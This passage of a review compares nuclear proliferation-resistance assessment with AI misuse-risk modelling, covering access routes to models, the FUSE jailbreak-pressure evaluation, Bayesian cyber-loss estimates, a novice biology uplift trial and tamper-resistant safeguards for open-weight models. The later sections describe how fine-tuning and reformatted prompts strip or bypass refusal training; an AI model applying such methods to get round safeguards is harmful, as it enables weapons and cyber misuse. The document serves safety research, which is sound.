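A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a state could divert material by route A or route B, and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of detecting either. Experts predict a 70 per cent chance that the state will choose A. The inspectors move cameras from B to A, which raises the chance of detection to 90 per cent on A and lowers it to 20 per cent on B. If the experts' prediction still holds, the overall chance of detection is:

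0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, or 69%

Inspection appears to have improved from 50 to 69 per cent, but a state that notices the cameras will choose B, where its chance of being caught has fallen to 20 per cent.

Treating the state's choice as a fixed input is a mistake. In 2008, a National Research Council committee found the same problem in the US government's bioterrorism assessments and recommended that analysts calculate the adversary's choices from the defences it faces. Game theory provides ways to do that. In 2013, another of the Council's committees thought such approaches promising but found no record of success in real situations, so it did not endorse adding them to the frameworks.

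The Generation IV method avoids part of this difficulty because analysts don't need to predict which pathway a state will choose. In the example, they would report 90 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B, so B's weakness would be obvious. But they still have to estimate how a state would behave along each pathway.

Data on real attempts are also scarce. Political scientists had counted fewer than twenty states that explored or pursued nuclear weapons and then gave up. Of the 184 states that had joined the non-proliferation treaty without nuclear weapons, fewer than ten (about 5 per cent at most) had broken their promise not to seek them. These figures give a rough idea of how often states cheat, but the cases are far too few to show how often inspectors catch a particular kind of diversion, or whether a state would prefer diversion to a hidden plant. Governments also keep weapons programmes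 secret, and people who worked on a successful one are unlikely to help analysts.

B. John Garrick, a specialist in probabilistic risk assessment, defended the approach in a note that the committee printed. He argued that its developers had designed it for subjects with very little information, and that the less people know about an important risk, the more they need to quantify it. His argument has some merit, because a wide range of probabilities shows uncertainty better than a confident label does. But an official learns little from a range of 5 to 90 per cent except that nobody knows the answer. The committee thought the technique could not make up for missing knowledge of the plant and the state. It recommended borrowing the safety engineers' procedures for questioning experts and recording uncertainty, which work even when the answer is very uncertain.

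### Acton's argument against a technical fix

Acton (2009), in *The Myth of Proliferation-Resistant Technology*, criticized the hopes that governments had placed in new reactors and fuel cycles. He began with the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that some problems, including population growth, have no technical solution, and he thought proliferation was another. He did not object to technology that makes diversion more difficult or easier to detect, but he considered the concept of proliferation resistance "at best irrelevant and at worst counterproductive" when people neglected the politics.

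One criticism starts from the premise that states seek weapons for political reasons, which a different reactor does not remove. Few people in the field would disagree, since the main methods are intended only to make proliferation harder. In *Proliferation Resistance*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, Pilat (2009) accepted that technology cannot stop a determined state but still thought it worthwhile to increase the cost, difficulty and time of proliferation.

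Acton's next, more damaging premise is that many technical barriers work only if the host state chooses to keep using the technology as intended. A fast breeder reactor has a core of plutonium fuel surrounded by a blanket of uranium, in which plutonium well suited to weapons builds up. Designers proposed reprocessing the blanket and core together, so that this plutonium would be mixed with the lower-quality plutonium from the core. Acton pointed out that a state could reprocess them separately, and that no technical, legal or political barrier would stop it.

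He made a similar point about the recycled CANDU fuel that the PRADA team used as its test case. The fuel would make the plutonium these reactors produce less attractive for weapons, but a country could buy a CANDU reactor to use this fuel and later legally run it on natural uranium. Better inspection would not solve this problem, because even if inspectors noticed the change of fuel at once, they would have no violation to report.

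However, the premise applies to some intrinsic features more than others. Cipiti, Cheng and colleagues estimate in *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection White Papers* that a state would have to divert 50,000 to 100,000 fuel pebbles from a pebble-bed reactor to obtain one significant quantity of uranium or plutonium. The operator cannot remove that obstacle by changing a procedure, although a state that could make different fuel might get around it. Acton's examples, by contrast, are mostly operating choices. Assessors could record whether the host state can legally and easily disable each barrier.

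Acton also argued that promoting supposedly resistant technology could spread dangerous capabilities. A reactor designed to burn plutonium is technically very similar to one that breeds it, so research on the first contributes to the second. If the plan for recycled CANDU fuel succeeded, more countries might buy CANDU reactors. If the United States began reprocessing with an advanced technique, other countries might follow by reprocessing too, but choose PUREX, which is relatively simple, well documented and legal.

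This part of the argument depends on predictions about other governments, for which Acton offered plausible reasons but little direct evidence. It is also in tension with the claim that politics matters far more than technology. If a state's decision to seek weapons has little to do with its fuel cycle, spreading a fuel cycle should do limited harm. Acton could answer that the two effects are unequal, because a state can drop a resistant operating practice in a day, while a reprocessing plant gives it a capability that lasts for decades. That seems right, and it reveals a gap in the methods, since an analyst who studies one plant will not detect harm that occurs in other countries.

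Finally, Acton criticised the claim that recycling could have indirect political benefits. The Department of Energy had argued that using recycled plutonium as fuel would reduce demand for enriched uranium, so fewer companies would enter the enrichment business. Acton replied that the cost of developing centrifuges already deterred anyone who wanted to make money. The small enrichment programmes that caused most concern, such as Pakistan's and Iraq's, had never been intended to make money. He found it somewhat more credible that lower demand would reassure countries worried about their fuel supply, but he thought suppliers could expand enrichment faster than anyone could build reactors.

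These premises support the conclusion that many technical barriers need political commitments to keep them in place, which is more modest than the article's title suggests. This conclusion is close to INPRO's basic principle that intrinsic features and extrinsic measures are both essential. Pilat added that technical barriers are least effective against advanced industrial states, which may therefore argue that only less advanced countries should adopt them. Those countries may see this as discrimination and refuse. He expected cheap measures with little effect on a plant's operation to be the most acceptable.

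Acton wanted governments to keep assessing proliferation resistance and to give the results more weight, but he wanted natural and political scientists to do the assessments together, using an agreed and unbiased method. He was particularly suspicious of assessments by organisations with a commercial interest. The French company Areva, a strong supporter of reprocessing, helped develop SAPRA, and its analysts concluded that the two ends of the fuel cycle were comparably resistant with or without reprocessing. According to Acton, analysts using the Generation IV method reached the opposite conclusion.

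The National Research Council committee later judged that the six methods gave consistent results, and that enrichment and reprocessing had the lowest barriers. Methods can agree about which steps are weakest, however, and still disagree about whether adding a weak step makes the whole fuel cycle less proliferation-resistant. Whether reprocessing makes proliferation easier is one of the main things a government would want to know, and if the answer depends on the method, officials have good reason to ask who designed the method.

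### The case for keeping the frameworks

Despite its criticisms, the National Research Council committee judged the basic procedure sound. Breaking a complicated fuel cycle into steps and examining each in the same way makes analysts consider possibilities they might otherwise miss and lets them compare designs consistently. The committee particularly valued the procedure for finding points of low resistance, where inspectors or other outside measures would do the most good. This use does not require an accurate total score. For example, showing that material is much easier to divert from one storage area than from the others helps inspectors decide where to put a camera.

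Trade-offs are another reason to use a systematic method. Pilat gave the example of radiation, which makes nuclear material harder to steal but also interferes with the measurements inspectors use to account for it. A designer who considered only theft might overlook this drawback. Pilat concluded that an internationally agreed method was "absolutely necessary", although he acknowledged that its users had to work with incomplete information and significant uncertainties.

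The National Research Council committee also saw value in frameworks for teaching and as a common vocabulary for international discussions, but did not think these benefits justified a new research programme. It recommended that the Department of Energy start with a few high-level questions about whether a proposed fuel cycle differs significantly in proliferation resistance from using fuel once. Analysts would return to these questions at each important stage of development, and might use a full framework once they had enough detail to justify the work. The committee also suggested that redoing old assessments with better elicitation and uncertainty analysis could make the results more credible, but it expected the results to remain of very limited value to policy makers.

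The working group's strongest reply is that policy makers are not its only audience. *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection (PR&PP) Evaluation Methodology* (van der Ende, 2025), a presentation on the group's behalf, lists several studies that applied the method to particular fast reactors, including the Belgian MYRRHA project and a European sodium-cooled design. Most of these studies were about designing reactors that are easier to inspect. They are a better answer to the complaint that nobody uses the method than to the complaint about how analysts question experts.

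The same presentation contains the more optimistic claim that analysts can identify all attractive targets and pathways if they make reasonable assumptions about the design and its protections. One diagram from the sodium fast reactor study contains 5,184 pathways, but all of them combine actions the analysts had already thought of. The National Research Council committee considered missed pathways a potential weakness of every approach it examined, including the case-by-case assessments officials preferred.

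### How the methods have changed

The working group has since put much of its effort into making the method easier to use early in design. In 2017 it began updating its 2011 white papers, which assess six reactor types and were written with their designers. A common template now makes the papers easier to compare. Cipiti and colleagues describe the discussion of resistance in each paper as a high-level, qualitative overview. The participants found little variation in resistance between sodium-cooled reactor designs. They reported that lead-cooled reactors do not need enrichment, a sensitive technology, but that their fuel cycle still uses plutonium.

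This is close to the simple early analysis that the committee recommended, and it avoids false precision by leaving out numerical scores. It does less to address bias, since the designers who help write a paper have an interest in how their reactor looks. Van der Ende's presentation recommends eliciting judgments from experts in several disciplines to make the analysis consistent. That improves the choice of experts but is less demanding than the procedure the committee had in mind.

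INPRO has changed more. Scherer and colleagues report that the revised manual has 11 criteria instead of 17, along with checklists, a worked example and better explanations of what counts as acceptable. These changes address a problem INPRO admitted in 2008, when its experts had not agreed on acceptance limits. Assessors who follow the manual also explain why a country chose more attractive material or technology when alternatives existed, so they have to deal with the choice of technology itself, which was one of Acton's concerns.

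The revised manual is narrower in scope and covers only declared material and facilities. It replaces the analysis of acquisition paths with an analysis of diversion paths, because the IAEA uses "acquisition path" for a wider study that includes possible hidden plants. The new scope is clearer, but a country could meet all 11 criteria without anyone considering what it might build in secret.

The Department of Energy's project on advanced reactors is the most direct attempt to reduce the role of opinion, using a repeatable calculation of intrinsic attributes. Chirayath and colleagues planned to test the attributes on four kinds of advanced reactor and a large conventional one, under normal operation and in specific misuse cases. *Assessing a Proliferation Resistance Methodology*, by Arno, Brunett and colleagues, describes the case study of a sodium-cooled fast reactor. The tests should produce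 a range of values for each attribute, which would at least show how much the result depends on how the operator runs the reactor. Hogue (2025) says the project team will present the results visually.

The new list also corrects the omission the committee had noticed in the department's earlier plan. Two of its twelve attributes are the time and the steps a state would need to turn material from the reactor into pure metal, so analysts would no longer judge the material only by its form when it leaves the reactor.

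An assessment with reproducible values still depends on subjective judgments about which attributes to include and how a designer should trade one against another. If the list omits something important, every team that follows the procedure will omit it too. Excluding international safeguards keeps the results useful for longer, since they do not depend on guesses about future inspections, but it leaves out a part of resistance that the committee considered equally important.

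At an industry forum in 2022, reactor companies asked how a reactor's location affects its proliferation resistance and physical protection, and the working group completed a study of this in December 2025. *Gen-IV Proliferation Resistance & Physical Protection Working Group Activities* (Cipiti, 2026) summarises the trade-offs. A sealed reactor core in a remote place is hard for a state to get into, but it is also harder to inspect. The remoteness keeps potential attackers away, but it also delays guards coming from elsewhere.

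As of April 2026, the group was also discussing a report on physical protection that would let companies use the method without doing a full analysis. More designers would probably use a shorter version, but they would have less opportunity to question experts formally or to test how uncertain the answers are, the areas where the committee had found the method weakest.

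## How AI misuse pathways are enumerated

AI researchers have no flow diagram to start from, and many of their published misuse pathways are short outlines. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes each pathway as a hazard leading to an event and then a consequence. For biological and similar weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin expands each outline into a flowchart of one example scenario and acknowledges that the flowcharts omit other plausible scenarios.

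Developers' own lists of pathways can also be incomplete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for publishing a single pathway for biological and chemical weapons without explaining why it believed it had considered all the relevant ones. More detailed methods are still rare. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), describes two current approaches and says only a few publications support them.

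For any misuse pathway, it helps to ask separately how someone gets a model they can use and what they must still do after the model has helped them. Nuclear analysts make a similar division between acquiring material and processing it.

### How someone gets a usable model

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common rules for when developers should strengthen their protections. In doing so they mention most of the access routes in this literature:

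- **Authorised access.** A provider may offer a hosted model to the public through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model), restrict it to vetted customers, or keep it for its own staff. A customer or an insider may then misuse it.
- **Someone else's access.** A person may use a compromised account or obtain access indirectly.
- **Downloaded weights.** Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model.
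- **Stolen weights.** A thief may take the weights of a model that its developer meant to keep private.
- **Another developer's model.** A person who cannot use one company's model may be able to use a different one.

Developers can easily overlook the last route because it lies outside the system they would normally assess. Anterola and colleagues point out that a company's protections are less effective if its competitors do not adopt comparable ones, and Google DeepMind acknowledges this in its safety framework. Since the routes are alternatives, closing one helps only to the extent that the others are closed to the same people.

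The access route also affects how much help the model can give, because someone with the weights can modify the model freely and a customer of a hosted service cannot. An assessor studying the later stages of a pathway therefore has to specify which route the person took.

### FUSE: from a question to a usable answer

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers only one route, a commercial API. Its assumed adversary has a general scientific education but no laboratory and no expertise in the dangerous field, and can question the model repeatedly. The paper defines a model's dangerous capability as its ability to advance this person along a path with three steps, called Know, Bypass and Act.

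| Link | Test in chemistry and biology | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Know | 3,773 multiple-choice questions | The model's knowledge, adjusted for the difficulty of each question |
| Bypass | 298 five-round conversations in which an automated tester applies increasing pressure | How well the model's defences hold, from 0 to 100 |
| Act | 200 open-ended technical questions | How often the model does not comply, and how actionable its answers are when it does, from 0 to 100 |

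Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models and reported the results separately for each link, much as the Generation IV method keeps its six measures apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same estimated knowledge, but their defence scores were 89.9 and 60.2, a difference that a test of knowledge alone would not have shown. When models with stronger defences did comply, their answers were no less actionable than those of other models.

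The framework can also combine the two figures for the Act link into an expected harm per question:

Expected harm = share of questions with a compliant answer × average actionability of those answers

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo complied every time, and its answers averaged 69.6 for harm, so its expected harm was also 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied with 89.5 per cent of the questions and its answers averaged 77.1, so its expected harm was 69.0. A developer who saw only the expected harm would not know that GPT-3.5-Turbo needed to refuse more often and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more dangerous answers.

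The defence scores describe the deployed service, not necessarily the model itself. Claude Opus 4 returned no text in 68 per cent of turns, probably because a filter on the provider's servers removed the answers. Jin and colleagues counted these empty turns as successful refusals. In the 76 conversations without empty turns, the model's average score was 69.4 instead of 89.9. Those conversations may not be typical, but the difference suggests that some of the measured defence would disappear if somebody stole the weights.

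"Act" is a slightly misleading name, because nobody in the test acts on the answers. The framework leaves out what happens in the physical world and any resulting harm. It also excludes AI systems that work autonomously for long periods, tampering with a model's training, and attacks through the tools connected to it. Because the framework assumes access through an API, it barely covers people who hold the weights.

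An assessor cannot multiply the three results to get the probability that someone completes the path, because they are in different units and each link has its own set of questions. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, also scored the conversations and answers. On a sample that three human experts marked too, its scores were 23.8 points higher than theirs for defence and 18.4 points higher for actionability. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

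### Why a capable model may not change what attackers do

Even a perfect test of the three links would not show whether criminals would choose to use the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make this argument about tests of hacking ability in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. To assess risk, analysts normally identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will cause an incident and what the consequences will be. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) identifies the hazard and helps estimate the frequency, but the rest depends on the attackers.

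Lukošiūtė and Swanda write that attackers might adopt an AI tool because it makes their operations cheaper, lets them attack many more victims at once, requires little expertise, or helps them avoid existing defences. The tool's impact then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who could not have attacked anyone before. A tool that saves a skilled criminal an hour may score as well on a benchmark as one that turns a beginner into a competent attacker.

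The main example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models can write convincing messages cheaply and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. An independent group that counts phishing attacks saw a sharp fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. The difficulty of writing messages probably never limited the number of attacks. Some scammers may prefer clumsy messages, since the people who reply to them are the easiest to deceive.

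This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Some attacks go unreported, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that attackers might simply have been adopting the technology gradually.

The researchers also ran their own test, using 100 realistic requests for technical help that an attacker might make. Three leading models from 2024 complied with at least 90 per cent of the requests but answered only 33 to 55 per cent correctly. Despite the high compliance rates, the researchers judged the risk to be moderate, because such help mostly speeds up known techniques for people who already have some skill.

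That judgment is out of date. Anterola and colleagues report results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, though with a larger computing budget. A tool that can do this might satisfy several of the conditions for adoption. The underlying argument still holds, because we can't tell from success in a simulation how many people would use the model or whom they would attack.

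One could object that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda agree that any framework, including theirs, will miss things, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The two positions are compatible if researchers present a benchmark score as a warning and not as an estimate of risk.

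### The Bayesian study of cyber misuse

Swanda later worked on *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which tries to estimate the missing quantities. The study models nine kinds of cyber attack and estimates the losses from each with and without AI. It classifies attackers on a five-level scale, from amateurs to the most capable states.

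| Attacker level | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| 1 (amateurs) | Phishing |
| 2 | Data theft; selling stolen access to other criminals |
| 3 | Overloading a victim's online services; ransomware against a small business; ransomware against a large one |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility; sabotage of a large one |
| 5 (leading states) | Espionage |

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes a method designed to map all possible risk scenarios for an AI model. In practice, the researchers combined types of attacker, target and attack, then cut the list to a manageable size. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, merged similar ones, and dropped any they thought unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure.

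Murray and colleagues also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This makes sense when experts' time is scarce, but the nine scenarios therefore can't show how widely AI increases cyber risk. The selection rules may also exclude the most worrying cases. If amateurs have never sabotaged a power station, for example, there are no past losses to compare with, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that estimating an entirely new kind of attack would require a different approach.

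#### Dividing an attack into stages

The researchers considered drawing an attack tree, which shows the sequences of steps that could lead to an attacker's goal. They rejected it because a tree for one network might not represent others, data at that level of detail are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities. Instead, they chose MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that divides attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or avoiding detection.

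A scenario includes a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. The attacker either succeeds or fails at each tactic, with no partial success. If an attack uses a tactic several times, experts give one probability covering all the uses. This makes the scenarios simpler than the event trees available to nuclear analysts, but the researchers admit that experts must account for much of the complexity in their own judgments.

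They then multiply four quantities:

Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

Suppose that 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers to 120, the attempts to 12 and the probability of success to 8 per cent, the loss rises to about $23 million, even though none of the changes is dramatic by itself. (These figures are invented.)

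Unlike the Generation IV method, this calculation includes how often people attempt an attack. Cyber attacks are common enough to estimate this frequency, whereas nuclear analysts have only a handful of cases. The data are still poor because criminals don't publish their failed attempts and victims often don't report attacks.

#### Benchmark scores and expert estimates

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues link each quantity to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and measure a model's ability by the hardest one it can complete. Experts then estimate the attacker's probability of success at a given stage, assuming a model can do a particular task.

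The link is weak for some stages. For example, phishing depends on the ability to deceive people, which neither benchmark measures. Models also do not always solve tasks in the expected order, so the hardest task completed is only an approximate measure.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists the researchers approached gave estimates for the scenario of ransomware against a small business. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their disagreements in a workshop and then estimated again. The National Research Council committee had found this sort of structured discussion missing from the nuclear methods.

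Each specialist had to make about 50 estimates for one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked the results. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human experts'. But they gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, and their estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts'. The simulated estimates for the other scenarios may therefore be too low.

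A Bayesian network connects the benchmark scores to the estimates. Coles and colleagues had used this kind of model to study why states seek nuclear weapons. The researchers sample from the experts' ranges many times to produce a distribution of annual losses, which shows the uncertainty in the result.

Researchers found that the best models available in October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios they studied. Models able to complete the hardest tasks in both benchmarks they used would increase losses further. In some scenarios, AI increased losses mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly by making each attack more likely to succeed.

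In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against a large business, the expected loss fell. The simulated experts explained this by saying that current AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. That effect probably wouldn't last, since an attacker can stop using a tool that doesn't help. The researchers also found that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. The researchers advise against using any of the exact figures to make decisions.

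#### What the study treats as independent

If an attack requires several tactics, the exact probability of success is:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × P(s₃ given s₁ and s₂) × …

Here s₁ means success at the first tactic, and so on. The formula holds even if the tactics are not independent. But an expert would have difficulty keeping ten earlier successes in mind, so experts in the study estimate the probability of success at each tactic given only success at the previous one and the benchmark score.

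The shortcut is exact if an attacker can succeed at one tactic only after succeeding at all the earlier ones. But Murray and colleagues say that the order in the formula need not match the order of the attack. When the two differ, the shortcut can lose information about the attacker's skill. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have an 80 per cent chance at each of three tactics, and the other half have a 20 per cent chance. The true probability of succeeding at all three is 26 per cent. The shortcut gives 23 per cent, and treating the tactics as independent gives 12.5 per cent. The shortcut is a reasonable compromise in this example, though the error could grow in a longer attack.

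Where either of two techniques would be enough, the study makes the stronger assumption that they succeed or fail independently. Two techniques that each work half the time then give a 75 per cent chance that at least one works, but the chance may be only 50 per cent if the same defence stops both. The study also leaves out improvements in defences, including defences that use AI.

#### Adding access to the calculation

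In the Bayesian study, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the model's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed a closed model's protections or because they have modified an open-weight model. They left out the probability of obtaining such access because determined attackers could get around the protections that existed at the time. They suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by this probability.

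Anterola and colleagues add a factor of this kind:

Harm under a release condition = exposure factor × harm under public API access

The factor is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 for open weights. The researchers estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyber attacks. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a provider would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. The researchers offer these figures, which rest largely on their own assumptions, as an illustration.

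A single exposure factor can also hide which attackers a restriction stops. Almost three-quarters of the estimated harm comes from large numbers of simple attacks by less capable criminals. A restriction that kept out most of those criminals would greatly reduce the total but might not stop a small group capable of sabotaging infrastructure. The fuller version of the model therefore has a separate exposure factor for each pathway.

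Anterola and colleagues also question how far the earlier estimates can be reused. They applied stage-by-stage probabilities from the ransomware scenario to an attack that takes over a whole network. They treat the result as a placeholder until experts can estimate the new scenario properly, because the two attacks are difficult at different stages.

### Stages that the model cannot complete

Cyber attacks can take place entirely on computers, but biological misuse also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so a model that answers every question correctly may still leave most of the work undone. If a person has a 50 per cent chance of finding the information they need and then a 2 per cent chance of completing all the practical work, their overall chance is 1 per cent. Perfect information would raise it only to 2 per cent, unless the model also helped with the practical work.

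Anterola and colleagues divide biological misuse into six stages and find that most tests of AI models concentrate on the stages that depend on information. They warn against assuming that the practical stages will always keep the risk low. Some practical stages can be completed in more than one way, and an analyst who considers only one way will underestimate the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to support a numerical threshold like the one they propose for cyber attacks.

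Different kinds of AI may also help at different stages. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) contrasts two reports. The National Academies found that specialised biological design tools could not yet produce a pandemic-level pathogen autonomously, while the RAND Corporation warned that general language models were approaching expert performance in biology. These findings could both be right, since the reports assessed different systems.

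#### A trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working on five tasks that together represented a process for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

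By design, the trial let participants use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. This removed most of the access problem, so any remaining difficulty came mainly from getting useful answers and acting on them.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not statistically significant. On one of those tasks, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that fell just short of significance. The language-model group tended to get further through the procedures even when they did not finish. When the researchers combined the results for all five tasks, they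 estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

These results fit the idea that practical skill limits what a novice can do with good information. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some laboratory techniques are easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. The models also made mistakes, particularly when choosing genetic sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

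The trial is weaker evidence that language models make no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but the actual rate was much lower, which left too few successes to compare. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

The study also covered only part of a pathway. Participants didn't have to obtain a laboratory or materials, because the researchers provided both, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. A real attempt would involve more obstacles, which a model might or might not help to overcome. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and a trained biologist might be better at asking the right questions and spotting wrong answers.

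Finally, the trial used models from mid-2025. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. They expected both the models and people's skill at using them to improve, so the trial can't show how much a novice would gain from the models available at the end of 2026.

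## Tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model has already completed the access stage of a misuse pathway, and the only AI safeguards left are those in the weights. These usually come from refusal training, whose effects a person can undo with a few steps of fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the weights slightly based on a batch of examples. Tamper-resistance researchers want an AI safeguard that survives such changes, or at least takes a lot of effort to remove, while the model stays useful for everything else.

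Some studies of tamper-resistant safeguards report the resources an attacker needs, such as the number of training steps, while others report how often attacks succeed or how capable the model is once the protection is gone. A model might take months to break and then prove very dangerous, or break in minutes and give the attacker nothing useful.

### Training against simulated tampering

Much of the debate has been about Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They assumed an attacker with full control of the weights but only enough computing power for about 500 steps of fine-tuning. Anyone who could afford much of the original training cost would not need to attack the model, because they could train their own without protections.

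The developer begins with an ordinary AI safeguard, such as one that pushes the model's internal response to text about biological weapons towards random noise. This need not resist tampering. The developer then trains the model against simulated attacks. In each round, the computer fine-tunes a temporary version of the model as an attacker might, and checks how far the dangerous ability comes back. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same kind of attack would recover less. In simplified form, the training tries to minimise:

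a × (dangerous ability after simulated tampering) + b × (damage to ordinary abilities)

The numbers a and b set the balance between the two aims. Without the second term, training could fill the model with noise, which would make it extremely resistant to tampering but useless.

How developers measure "dangerous ability" in the first term also matters. In an earlier approach, developers trained the model to maximize the attacker's errors. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this disrupted only the first few steps of a simulated attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. They instead trained the model to stay uncertain about dangerous text, and this eventually held up throughout the simulated attack.

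The researchers tested TAR on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights, using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge related to weapons but are not dangerous in themselves. Guessing scores 25 per cent. On the biology questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5 per cent. With TAR, it scored 28.1 per cent before tampering and averaged 35.2 per cent after 26 different attacks. Models with other protections averaged between 61 and 66 per cent after the same attacks.

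The protection lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also weaker against some attacks that differed from those simulated during training. A version of TAR meant to preserve refusals had a smaller effect. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model.

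The WMDP scores measure the capability an attacker can recover in a limited number of steps, usually 500. They don't measure how many more steps the attacker would need to recover the rest.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and a similar method, Representation Noising, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. For each method, they considered only the kinds of attacker that its developers had assumed.

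For TAR, Qi and colleagues ran three of the original attacks five times each, with random variation in the training. The scores that Tamirisa and colleagues had reported fell within the range of the new results. But in the most successful run of each attack, the model scored more than 60 per cent on the biology questions, close to the score of the unprotected model. The developers' own tests of Representation Noising had included no random variation, and some attacks succeeded completely once Qi and colleagues introduced it.

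An attacker can try again after a failure. An attack with a 30 per cent chance of working has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of working at least once in five independent attempts. An average over several runs can therefore make a protection look much better than it is, just as averaging over diversion points can hide the weakest part of a nuclear fuel cycle.

Small changes to the attack settings or the software also made attacks more reliable. With one version of TAR, the researchers raised the model's score from about 25 per cent to more than 45 per cent without tampering with it, just by putting the same questions in a different format, so it still had much of the knowledge it appeared to have lost. The developers had meanwhile found an error in their training data and released a second version. This version did not have the same weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such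 as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 74.4 per cent for the original model, and complied more often with harmful requests on other subjects.

According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, had claimed that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In a revised version of the TAR paper that cites the re-evaluation, the developers claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

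Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern across the field. Developers often report that their methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but in tests by outside teams the best methods last only several hundred training steps. These figures are hard to compare because a single step often processes dozens of examples, so several hundred steps can cover ten thousand examples or more. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the estimate of several hundred steps.

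### TamperBench

Defences were hard to compare because researchers had used different attacks, test questions and definitions of success. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two simulate accidents, in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals. Six deliberately fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests, and one alters the model's internal workings while it runs.

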